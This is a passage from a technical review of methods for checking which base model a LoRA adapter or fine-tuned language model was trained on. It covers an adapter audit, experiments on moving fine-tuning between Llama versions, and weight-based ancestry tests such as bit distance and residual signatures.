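In an appendix, the researchers add checks that look at content: the digest of the base, the tokenizer check, and an output-divergence test. The divergence test runs the model on ten short prompts, with and without the adapter, and compares three things:

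- the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token
- whether both versions rank the same token first
- which characters appear in the two 32-token continuations, as the share of all characters used that appear in both

For the first comparison they use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p* and *q* are the two sets of probabilities, then

KL = Σ *p*(*t*) ln( *p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*) )

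with the sum over all tokens *t*. Identical probabilities give zero. If one version splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the other gives them 72 and 28 per cent, the KL divergence is about 0.10.

| Adapter | Required checks | Delta norm | Tokenizer check | KL | Same first choice | Character overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | pass | 16.62 | ok | 0.42 | 6 of 10 | 0.67 |
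| Code | pass | 1.73 | ok | 0.04 | 8 of 10 | 0.87 |
| General language | pass | 1.07 | ok | 0.01 | 7 of 10 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | pass | 1.55 | ok | 0.06 | 6 of 10 | 0.82 |
| Second code adapter | fail (norm) | 0.02 | warn | 0.00 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 adapter | fail (declared base) | 46.1 | ok | 0.10 | 8 of 10 | 0.75 |

#### The adapter that does almost nothing

The second code adapter, TianJun1's *llama3.1-8b-code-reflector-lora*, is a 160 MB file whose matrices multiply out to almost zero. Aharon and colleagues don't explain how this happened. LoRA training starts with *B* at zero, so a run that barely trained would produce a file like this.

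The divergence test confirms the result. The model's top prediction stayed the same on all ten prompts, and the KL divergence before rounding was −0.001. A true KL divergence can't be negative, so the negative value is numerical error.

This adapter also received the only tokenizer warning in the set, because its repository includes tokenizer files whose digests differ from the base's. The warning seems to be a coincidence, since a different tokenizer file doesn't make an adapter's weights vanish. The tokenizer check missed the adapter made for the wrong base.

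#### The adapter for the previous version

Every check except the comparison of names let Blackroot's Llama 3 adapter through.

The tokenizer check probably had nothing to examine. The missing tokenizer files and the size of the weights file suggest this, as does the adapter's training script, which targets only the seven attention and feed-forward matrices in each layer.

The norm check has no upper limit, so a norm of 46.1 passes as easily as 1.07.

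In the divergence test, the adapter's KL of 0.10 is well within the range of the four approved adapters, from 0.01 to 0.42. The test also uses only ten prompts, so if two versions agree on eight of them, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 45 to 97 per cent. More prompts would make the numbers more precise, but the test would still measure only how much an adapter changes the model. Adapters on the right base change it by very different amounts, and there is no record of what this adapter does on Llama 3 to compare with.

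Aharon and colleagues acknowledge this failure, which is why they still require the comparison of names. But if the publisher had typed "3.1" instead of "3", the adapter would have passed the entire audit.

The upload date provides some evidence about the base, but the audit didn't use it. A January 2025 copy of Blackroot's file listing dates the weights file to eight months earlier, about May 2024. Meta released Llama 3.1 that July, so a member of the public could not have trained the adapter on it. A date can rule out a base this way only if the adapter is older than the base, and it couldn't show that an adapter from 2025 belongs to Llama 3.1.

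The researchers also audited four adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and found that one declared v0.1 as its base and another declared v0.2. The norms of these two, 3.6 and 7.2, did not stand out from the 5.2 and 7.5 of the two that passed, so again only the declared base revealed the mismatch.

### How much damage the excluded adapters did

To measure the effect of the audit, Aharon and colleagues added different sets of adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength, by simply summing the weight changes. They tested the results on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The scores are the shares of problems solved:

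| Adapters added | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.707 | 0.628 |
| the four approved adapters | 0.615 | 0.476 |
| the four, plus the near-zero adapter | 0.612 | 0.476 |
| the four, plus the Llama 3 adapter | 0.381 | 0.409 |
| the four, plus both excluded adapters | 0.367 | 0.427 |
| mathematics, general language, and both excluded adapters | 0.491 | 0.402 |

The near-zero adapter makes no difference, as expected from its norm. The Llama 3 adapter lowers the GSM8K score from 0.615 to 0.381, a loss of 23.4 percentage points. The paper's text gives 22.2 points, apparently because it subtracts from 0.603, the score of the four approved adapters in an earlier run. Either loss is far larger than the standard error of about 1.3 points. The loss on HumanEval is 6.7 points, or 11 problems, and could be due to chance.

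The last row is the set the researchers had before the audit. It scores 12.4 points below the four approved adapters, and the researchers attribute essentially all of this drop to the Llama 3 adapter. But the last two rows differ only in the code and medicine adapters, which both passed the audit. Adding those two to the other four lowers the score from 0.491 to 0.367, which is also 12.4 points. On their own, these two adapters have little effect on GSM8K. The damage from an adapter therefore depends heavily on which other adapters are in the sum, and we can't use these comparisons to assign a fixed share of it to any one adapter.

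### Whether the wrong base caused the damage

Aharon and colleagues attribute the loss to the version mismatch. They say the adapter's changes line up with Llama 3's weights but are "largely uncorrelated" with Llama 3.1's, so the changes act like noise. They don't report measuring this. They also never ran the adapter on Llama 3, and they don't report its GSM8K score when it is the only adapter on Llama 3.1.

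Without those runs, two other explanations remain. One is the size of the Llama 3 adapter's change. Its norm is almost three times that of the mathematics adapter and at least 26 times that of each of the other three. If the changes point in unrelated directions, their squared norms add up, so the four approved adapters together have a norm of about 16.8, and adding the Llama 3 adapter raises it to about 49.

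Large changes can do harm even on the right base. When the researchers halved the combined change from the four approved adapters, the GSM8K score rose from 0.603 to 0.705, almost the same as with no adapters. But across different adapters, the size of the change is a poor predictor of harm. The general-language adapter, with a norm of 1.07, lowers the score by 5.3 points on its own, while the mathematics adapter, with a norm of 16.62, lowers it by 4.7.

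Much of the Llama 3 adapter's norm comes from the rank-stabilized scaling rule set in its training script. With rank 64 and α = 32, that rule gives a scale of 32/√64 = 4. Under the original rule, the scale would be 32/64 = 0.5, and the same matrices would have a norm of about 5.8.

The other explanation is what the adapter learned. It is an experiment in role-play and storytelling. Its author first trained on about a gigabyte of text using the plain Llama 3 model, then moved to the Instruct version for another 100 MB of story-writing instructions. The aim was to bring back some of the plain model's style. An adapter like this could easily make a model worse at mathematics, even on Llama 3. (The two stages also mean that the declared base, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, describes only the second part of its training.)

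In the Mistral experiment, one adapter matched its declared base, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and passed both checks but still harmed the model's performance. The adapter was trained for calling software functions, and on its own it lowered the model's GSM8K score from 0.498 to 0.365, a loss of 13.3 points.

Some further runs could separate the explanations:

1. Test the Llama 3 adapter alone on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compare each score with that of the unmodified model. If the losses are similar, the wrong base isn't the main cause.
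2. Scale the adapter down to the norm of the mathematics adapter and repeat the test on Llama 3.1.
3. Train a new adapter on the same stories, starting from Llama 3.1, and test that.

The first comparison would be the most informative and needs little compute, since the researchers ran their experiments on a single graphics card. The third would require the author's training data.

### Moving fine-tuning between versions

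Other researchers have deliberately applied fine-tuning from one version of a model to another. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, used the same two Llama versions. They subtracted a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards, and added the difference to the other version:

new model = *W*(3.1) + [ *W*(3, fine-tuned) − *W*(3) ]

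They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on three languages and added each change to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without further training. These are the percentages of correct answers on a multiple-choice test in each language:

| Language | Llama 3, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 with the change from Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 30.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Sinhala | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 |
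| Turkish | 43.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |

The Turkish training worked as well on the wrong version as on the right one. The change brought no benefit in Sinhala, but Llama 3.1 was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3, and the loss was small. Lin and colleagues also added the entire difference between Llama 3 and its Instruct version to the base Llama 3.1. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.6 to 79.8 per cent, compared with 86.5 for Meta's own Instruct version of 3.1.

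These results suggest that changes trained on Llama 3 are not just noise when applied to Llama 3.1. However, the changes came from full fine-tuning rather than LoRA, and none involved storytelling.

The same paper also shows that a wrong base can do serious damage. OLMo 2 7B is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which published checkpoints from different points in its training. Lin and colleagues treated five of these as successive versions. They fine-tuned each one on the same mathematics data and applied the resulting changes to the others. The final checkpoint scores 65.5 per cent on GSM8K before any change:

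| Checkpoint that the change comes from | Effect on that checkpoint | Score of the final checkpoint with the change |
|---|---|---|
| step 300,000 of the main training | 13.2 → 45.1 | 19.6 |
| step 600,000 | 19.4 → 50.7 | 17.3 |
| step 929,000, the end of the main training | 24.4 → 60.4 | 70.3 |
| halfway through a shorter second stage | 64.5 → 75.7 | 77.1 |

Unlike the audit, this experiment varies only the base, because each row applies the same change to two bases. Changes from the first two checkpoints improve scores on their own base but lower them by more than 45 points on the final one. Changes from later checkpoints improve scores on both. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between versions whose weights are close enough that models on a straight line between them also perform well.

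#### Tests with LoRA adapters

In *PortLLM*, Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, then trained the model further on a general instruction dataset and loaded the old adapters onto the result. On most of their seven tasks, the old adapters did about as well as new ones trained on the updated model. On GSM8K, the old adapter did better, scoring 41.3 per cent compared with 35.0 per cent for the new one.

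Their mathematical explanation is weaker than their experiments. They argue that the old adapter can replace a new one because the difference between the two is tiny compared with the model's weights. But the adapter itself is also tiny by that standard, and it raised the updated model's GSM8K score from 15.2 to 41.3 per cent, so a small difference in weights can have a large effect.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, got less encouraging results from a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the model further on biomedical papers, then product reviews, then computer science papers, then news. After each stage, they loaded an adapter trained on the original model for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The adapter always did worse than on the original model, but better than no adapter. Of the four stages, it did best after news, when the model had received the most additional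 training, so the amount of training alone doesn't predict how well an adapter transfers.

In another test, they updated the model on the dataset that Khan and colleagues used and combined the update with the old adapter, both at full strength:

| Test | Updated model alone | With the old adapter | With a new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.5% | 52.4% | 81.4% |
| Sorting news posts into 20 topics | 3.7% | 35.6% | 76.2% |

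The scores without an adapter are suspiciously low. MMLU questions have four options, so 24.5 per cent is close to what guessing would give, while Lin and colleagues measured 66.8 per cent for the plain Llama 3.1 8B. The old adapter may raise the score partly by getting the model to answer in the expected format. The large gap between the old and new adapters is better evidence.

In both LoRA studies, the researchers updated the base model themselves instead of using two official releases, and Meta may have changed much more between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Some updates make it impossible to transfer an adapter. *Heirloom* (2026), a study of personal adapters on phones, describes an upgrade to a base with fewer layers, different attention matrices and a new vocabulary. An old adapter can't be attached to such a base, so the problem is at least obvious.

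These studies suggest that a wrong base can cause damage, but they make it doubtful that one caused most of the 23-point loss in the audit. In the closest comparison, which used the same two Instruct models, transfer was good. The Llama 3 adapter's unusual size and training could explain the loss on their own, or they could make the effect of a mismatch worse.

An adapter may work well on a model even if it was trained on a different version, so good performance doesn't confirm which base it was trained on.

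### How common mismatches are

The researchers picked the six candidates by hand, so two failures in six says little about the Hub as a whole. To estimate how often adapters fail, Aharon and colleagues searched the Hub for LoRA adapters to each of several models, removed duplicates and the adapters they had already examined, shuffled the rest, and audited 40 per model:

| Model searched for | Passed both checks | Named another base | Near-zero norm |
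|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6 of 40 | 15 of 35 | 10 of 35 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0 of 40 | 26 of 27 | 1 of 27 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 of 40 | 81% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 of 40 | 81% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 40 | 91% | 3% |

The last two columns count only adapters whose files loaded. Across the first two models, 6 of 80 adapters passed, and 41 of the 62 that loaded listed a different base.

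The Hub's search returns results that resemble the query, so the 41 adapters shouldn't be counted as mislabeled. A search for Mistral 7B adapters, for example, finds many for v0.1 and v0.2, which may work well on the base they name. The numbers measure how often someone would pick an adapter for the wrong base by relying on the search results without reading the configuration files, which is also how the researchers interpret them. The sample follows the site's ranking, so it isn't a random selection of the adapters on the Hub.

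Some of the failures may be false alarms. The paper gives the NousResearch re-upload as the expected name for Llama, so an exact comparison would reject an adapter that correctly names Meta's own repository. The paper doesn't list the names found in the sample or state whether the audit accepted aliases.

The count of near-zero norms is also uncertain. If the researchers used the same threshold of 1.0, the count could include working adapters, because the general-language adapter is only just above that threshold and clearly affects the model. The Llama counts of 6 passes, 15 mismatches and 10 near-zero norms also leave at least 4 of the 35 loaded adapters unexplained.

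### An earlier filter

A different way of collecting adapters gives a more favourable picture. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, assembled 958 public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is the project that Aharon and colleagues criticize for screening out only wrong shapes and invalid numbers. The criticism leaves out the first step, which was to select adapters by their stated base. Liu and colleagues then removed several groups:

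- adapters without license information or a safetensors file
- other kinds of adapter, and LoRA adapters with certain advanced settings
- adapters whose shapes didn't fit the stated base
- adapters with abnormally large or invalid weights

This filter should have excluded the Llama 3 adapter, because its configuration names Llama 3. It could have let the near-zero adapter through, since the list sets no lower limit on size. Liu and colleagues also accepted adapters trained on quantized copies of the base, which an exact comparison of names would reject.

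The 958 adapters also show that the low pass rate in the audit's sample doesn't mean adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are rare. Liu and colleagues collected another 1,956 adapters for a single version of Qwen3.

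## Signs of ancestry in the weights themselves

Both the audit and the filter that Liu and colleagues used depend on the declared base. If the base is undeclared or disputed, the weights are the remaining evidence. A verifier can compare a merged model or a full fine-tune directly with a candidate base, but has to compare an adapter with other adapters.

### Tensors that fine-tuning left untouched

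The most convincing sign of ancestry is a large tensor that is identical in both models, which a verifier can find by comparing tensor digests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a merge normally leaves some tensors unchanged, including the embedding and the output layer.

One matching tensor can be enough. The embedding has 525 million entries, and two training runs don't arrive at the same values by chance. Even Li, who tried to reproduce Pythia's weights, didn't match them exactly. Small tensors are weaker evidence, because a vector of all ones or all zeros could appear in unrelated models. The verifier should also test the other candidate bases, since a tensor shared by Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 can't show which of them is the base.

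Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, measured how much exact duplication there is on the Hub. Their purpose was to save disk space, and their storage system later became *ZipLLM* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026). Of 5.7 million model files on the site, about 1.2 million were duplicates. They then took a random sample of 1,742 repositories from five model families, 20 TB in all, and looked for duplicates of different sizes:

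| Unit compared | Share of the data that was redundant |
|---|---|
| whole files | 3.8% |
| whole layers | 7.5% |
| single tensors | 11.1% |
| small chunks of bytes | 12.1% |

Identical files contain identical tensors, so the 11.1 per cent includes the 3.8. The other 7 per cent, approximately, is in tensors that match even though their files don't. These are shares of storage, so they don't show how many derivatives have a tensor in common with their base. Checkpoints from one training run in the same repository would also count as duplicates of each other.

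Comparing hashes of chunks reveals slightly more shared data than comparing hashes of whole tensors, probably because some fine-tuned models extend the vocabulary. If a trainer adds one token, the hash of the whole embedding tensor changes, even though nearly all its rows are copied from the base model. A verifier can detect the copied rows by hashing each row separately.

### Bit distance

Full fine-tuning usually changes every large tensor, but only slightly. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-8B from those of three of its fine-tunes, the differences were tightly clustered around zero. The differences were much larger when they subtracted Llama's weights from those of three models in the Mistral 7B v0.3 family, whose inner matrices have the same shapes.

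To turn this into a test, they count differing bits. If *w*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the weights at position *i* in two models with *n* weights each, the bit distance is

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ H(*w*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ)

where H is the number of bits in which the two stored numbers differ. In unrelated bf16 models, the sign bit and the seven fraction bits each differ about half the time, which contributes about four bits to the distance, and the exponent bits add the rest. Between a model and its fine-tune, the sign almost never changes and most of the differences are in the lowest fraction bits.

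The measure is a little erratic for single weights. Going from 1 to the next larger bf16 number, 1.0078, changes one bit, while going to the next smaller, 0.9961, changes eight. These jumps average out over billions of weights.

Wang and colleagues calculated the distance between every pair of 311 models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. They linked pairs closer than a fixed threshold, and most links joined models from the same family.

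Simulated fine-tuning, which added random changes to random weights, gave distances from 3.5 to 6 for related models. Actual pairs from different families were above 6. The threshold for calling two models related was nevertheless set at 4, which gave the right answer for 93.5 per cent of pairs. That excludes most of the simulated range for related models, so the simulation doesn't explain the choice very well.

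This is probably because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are only about 4 bits apart. A higher threshold would put them in one family. But with the threshold at 4, a small difference in the weights can decide the result, and this is the pair a verifier most needs to tell apart.

Measuring the distance to every candidate base and choosing the closest is safer. Wang and colleagues' system does this when a model's description is incomplete. This could help identify the base of the fine-tune called "llama31", whose digest matched none of the Llama models. If it came from Llama-3.1-8B, it should be closer to that model than to Llama-3-8B. However, the 93.5 per cent accuracy applies to the threshold, not to choosing between two close versions.

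### Centered residual signatures

Comparing weights position by position fails if someone has rearranged them. The feed-forward layer in each block of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 internal units, and their order is arbitrary. A publisher can shuffle them, along with their connections, and the model will still produce the same outputs. But most of the feed-forward weights will be in new positions, so they will seem to differ from the base as much as an unrelated model's weights would.

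Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a score that this kind of shuffling doesn't affect. It applies to two models with the same number of blocks and the same hidden size *d*:

1. For each block, multiply the matrix that leads out of the feed-forward layer by the matrix that leads into it: *M* = *W*(out) *W*(in). In Llama these are down_proj and up_proj, and *M* is 4,096 by 4,096.
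2. Subtract the average diagonal entry from every diagonal entry: *R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) *I*. Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries and *I* is the identity matrix.
3. Treat each *R* as one long vector and calculate the cosine similarity between every block of one model and every block of the other. Pair up the blocks so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Average the similarities of the paired blocks.

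Identical models score 1 and unrelated models score close to 0. Shuffling the units reorders the rows of *W*(in) and the columns of *W*(out) in the same way, so *M* is the same sum in a different order. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by some number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves *M* unchanged.

#### What unrelated models have in common

The second step removes a similarity that comes from training in general. Each block adds its output to its input, so it only has to learn a correction to that input. After training, the diagonal entries of *M* tend to be negative and unusually large in total. Thakur and Khoury suspect this happens because the two matrices receive linked training signals, but they call the explanation plausible rather than proven. The pattern didn't appear when they trained a network without the connection that carries a block's input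 past it.

They found the pattern in GPT-2, BERT, Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. It is so regular that they could match every *W*(in) with its *W*(out) when given all of a model's feed-forward matrices in random order. The pattern can't establish ancestry on its own, because every trained model has it.

A small example shows how it can create a false match. Suppose two unrelated models have these products:

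| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| *M* in model A | −3, 1 | 1, −3 |
| *M* in model B | −3, 1 | −1, −3 |

Their cosine similarity is 0.9, almost entirely because of the diagonal. Subtracting −3 from each diagonal entry leaves (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1, 0), whose similarity is zero.

In real models the effect is much weaker. Among independently trained copies of a small GPT-2 design, the average similarity was 0.027 before the subtraction and 0.0015 after it. The diagonal part makes up about 2.4 per cent of the squared size of *M* in these models, close to the false similarity it causes. Related and unrelated pairs were perfectly separated even without the subtraction, so in this test the subtraction widened the margin but didn't change which pairs were classified as related.

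#### Which changes the score survives

For this benchmark, Thakur and Khoury trained eight models of about 30 million weights on simple stories, each from its own random start. They modified them in several ways and tested three of the eight, with these results:

| Second model in the pair | Pairs | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| merged with a LoRA adapter | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
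| fine-tuned | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| pruned (30 to 70% of weights set to zero) | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| trained from scratch to imitate the first model | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| independently trained | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

No unrelated pair scored above 0.004. The imitators matter because a model that copies another's behaviour can look like its descendant in output tests. But the fine-tuning was mild, just one more pass over the kind of stories the models were already trained on.

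Public models provide a harder test. Thakur and Khoury compared Llama 2 7B with three documented derivatives and seven independently trained models of the same dimensions:

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.995 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.996 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.336 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.0004 |
| the other six independent models | between −0.00005 and 0.00002 |

The paper's text puts all seven independent models within 0.00005 of zero, but its table lists OpenLLaMA at 0.0004. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training than the other two derivatives, scores far lower than they do but still hundreds of times higher than any independent model.

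The cosine similarity of the raw weights, a much simpler measure, also separates the small models perfectly if nobody has disguised them, but it fails after shuffling, while the new score does not. Thakur and Khoury shuffled the feed-forward units in fine-tunes of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Their score changed by less than one ten-millionth, while the raw similarity to the base dropped by at least 0.93, to 0.07 at most. That is lower than the raw similarity of two unrelated pairs, Llama 2 with OpenLLaMA (0.09) and Llama 3 with Mistral (0.16).

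#### How to defeat it

Someone who knows the method can train away the sign of ancestry. Thakur and Khoury adjusted the weights of a small network to lower the score while keeping the outputs as similar as possible. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model raised the network's error by only 1.5 per cent. Pushing it reliably below that level raised the error by 12 per cent. They didn't try this on a language model, so how much its error would rise is unknown.

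Rotation may be an easier way. A block's input and output are lists of *d* numbers, and rotating this whole space turns *M* into *QMQ*ᵀ, which destroys the similarity. In a Llama model, each normalization layer multiplies every dimension by its own learned factor, but a publisher can multiply those factors into the matrices that follow, set the factors to one, and then rotate. The model still computes the same function, apart from rounding. Thakur and Khoury therefore seem too optimistic when they argue that the factors prevent anyone from rotating a Llama model without changing its outputs.

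A low score is therefore weak evidence against ancestry if the publisher had a motive to hide it.

### The direction of an adapter's change

For an adapter, the evidence has to come from the weight changes alone. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) found that the direction of these changes depends on the adapter's base.

They join all of an adapter's changes *sBA* into one long vector and compare two adapters by the cosine similarity *C* of their vectors. As with the delta norm, the small matrices are enough for the calculation:

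⟨*sBA*, *s′B′A′*⟩ = *ss′* tr[ (*BᵀB′*)(*A′Aᵀ*) ]

The formula also works for adapters of different ranks, and the base's weights don't appear in it.

#### Why the direction depends on the base

An attention head compares a query with a key by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The total stays the same if the entries of both are reordered in the same way, or if the same entry changes sign in both. Many arrangements of a model's weights are therefore equivalent, and the one a model has after training depends on its random starting weights. An adapter trained on a rearranged copy is rearranged in the same way.

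Two adapters for separately trained bases therefore have their entries in unrelated orders with unrelated signs, even if they learned the same task. When the entries are multiplied together, positive and negative products mostly cancel. Kawamoto and colleagues prove that the average of *C* is zero in this case. If the changes are spread evenly over *L* blocks of rows, one for each head and matrix, and each block has *h* rows, then the average of *C*² is at most

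1/(*Lh*)

Their models have 288 such blocks with 64 rows each, so a typical cosine should be no larger than about 0.007.

Because *B* starts at zero, all runs on the same base and task begin with the same slope of the loss. Different runs then take different paths, but all of them move partly in the same downhill direction. The proof of this covers only a simplified form of training, so the measurements matter more:

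| Pair of adapters | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| same base, same task | 0.424 |
| same base, different tasks | 0.0142 |
| different bases, same task | 0.0002 |

#### Identifying the base

To identify an unknown adapter's base, the verifier collects reference adapters for each candidate base, averages the unknown adapter's cosine similarity with each candidate's adapters, and picks the candidate with the highest average. Kawamoto and colleagues tested this on seven versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text. The versions have the same architecture but were trained on different data. The team trained three adapters per version on each of eight image-classification tasks, for a total of 168.

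When the references included the adapter's own task, cosine similarity identified the base of all 168 adapters. Comparing the size of the changes in each layer did too, so this test was too easy to show that direction matters. With the adapter's own task removed from the references, cosine similarity still identified all 168, although the averages it used were near 0.014, while comparing sizes identified only 44.

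The method can also detect when none of the candidates is the true base. When the true base was missing from the candidates, the highest cosine was always lower than for any adapter whose base was included, so a threshold could separate the two cases perfectly.

#### Where it gets difficult

Kawamoto and colleagues got a much weaker result on a different question, whether a combined adapter contains a particular registered adapter. They added up two, four or seven adapters and compressed the sum to rank 16. The registered adapter was easy to detect when the comparison was a sum without it. They then made comparison sums in which a "hard negative", another adapter trained separately on the same base and task, replaced the registered one. With the threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, their best detector found only 52 per cent of the sums that contained the registered adapter.

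This is expected, since two such adapters have an average cosine of 0.42. It doesn't count against identifying bases, because both adapters in a hard negative have the same base. But a verifier could face the equivalent problem when two bases are closely related, and Kawamoto and colleagues did not test near-duplicate checkpoints or any language models.

Their theory suggests that such pairs would be difficult. It assumes that the bases have unrelated internal arrangements, and they note that this assumption can fail if both descend from a common checkpoint. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are closer in bit distance than unrelated models, and Lin and colleagues transferred fine-tuning from one to the other with good results. Both findings suggest that the two models have largely the same arrangement. If so, adapters for them would point in similar directions, and Blackroot's Llama 3 adapter might resemble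 references for either version.

Someone could test this with fairly little compute by training a few adapters on each version using the same data, then checking whether cosines are reliably higher within a version than between versions. The 958 public adapters that Liu and colleagues collected could provide more references for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, if their declared bases are correct.

### Exact matches and error rates

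A matching digest for a large tensor needs no threshold and no collection of other models, but changing one number destroys the match.

Statistical tests survive such changes, but their results mean something only in comparison with models known to be unrelated. Thakur and Khoury call two models related if their score is higher than that of every independent model they have for comparison. If a suspect model is in fact unrelated, it is as likely as any of the *n* comparison models to have the highest score. The chance of a false match is then

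1/(*n* + 1)

With the seven independent models in the Llama 2 test, the guaranteed error rate is 12.5 per cent. The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 makes an error look far less likely than that, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Guaranteeing an error rate of 5 per cent would take 19 independent models with the right dimensions, and few architectures have that many.

A threshold set for one architecture also can't be used for another. Among Thakur and Khoury's smallest networks, which are 48 units wide, unrelated models scored up to 0.20. For Llama 2, that score would be strong evidence of ancestry.

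Testing more candidates increases the risk of a false match. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, a verifier who compares a model with 50 unrelated bases should expect two or three false matches. If a model is available only through an online service, a verifier can test its outputs instead of its weights. *STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) detected 87.8 per cent of related pairs this way at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces a list of candidates designed to include every true ancestor at least 95 per cent of the time.

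A correct match may not show which model is the base, because Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions and is high for any two models with a recent common ancestor. Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna both score above 0.99 with Llama 2 7B, so they must score at least 0.98 with each other, although neither is the other's base.
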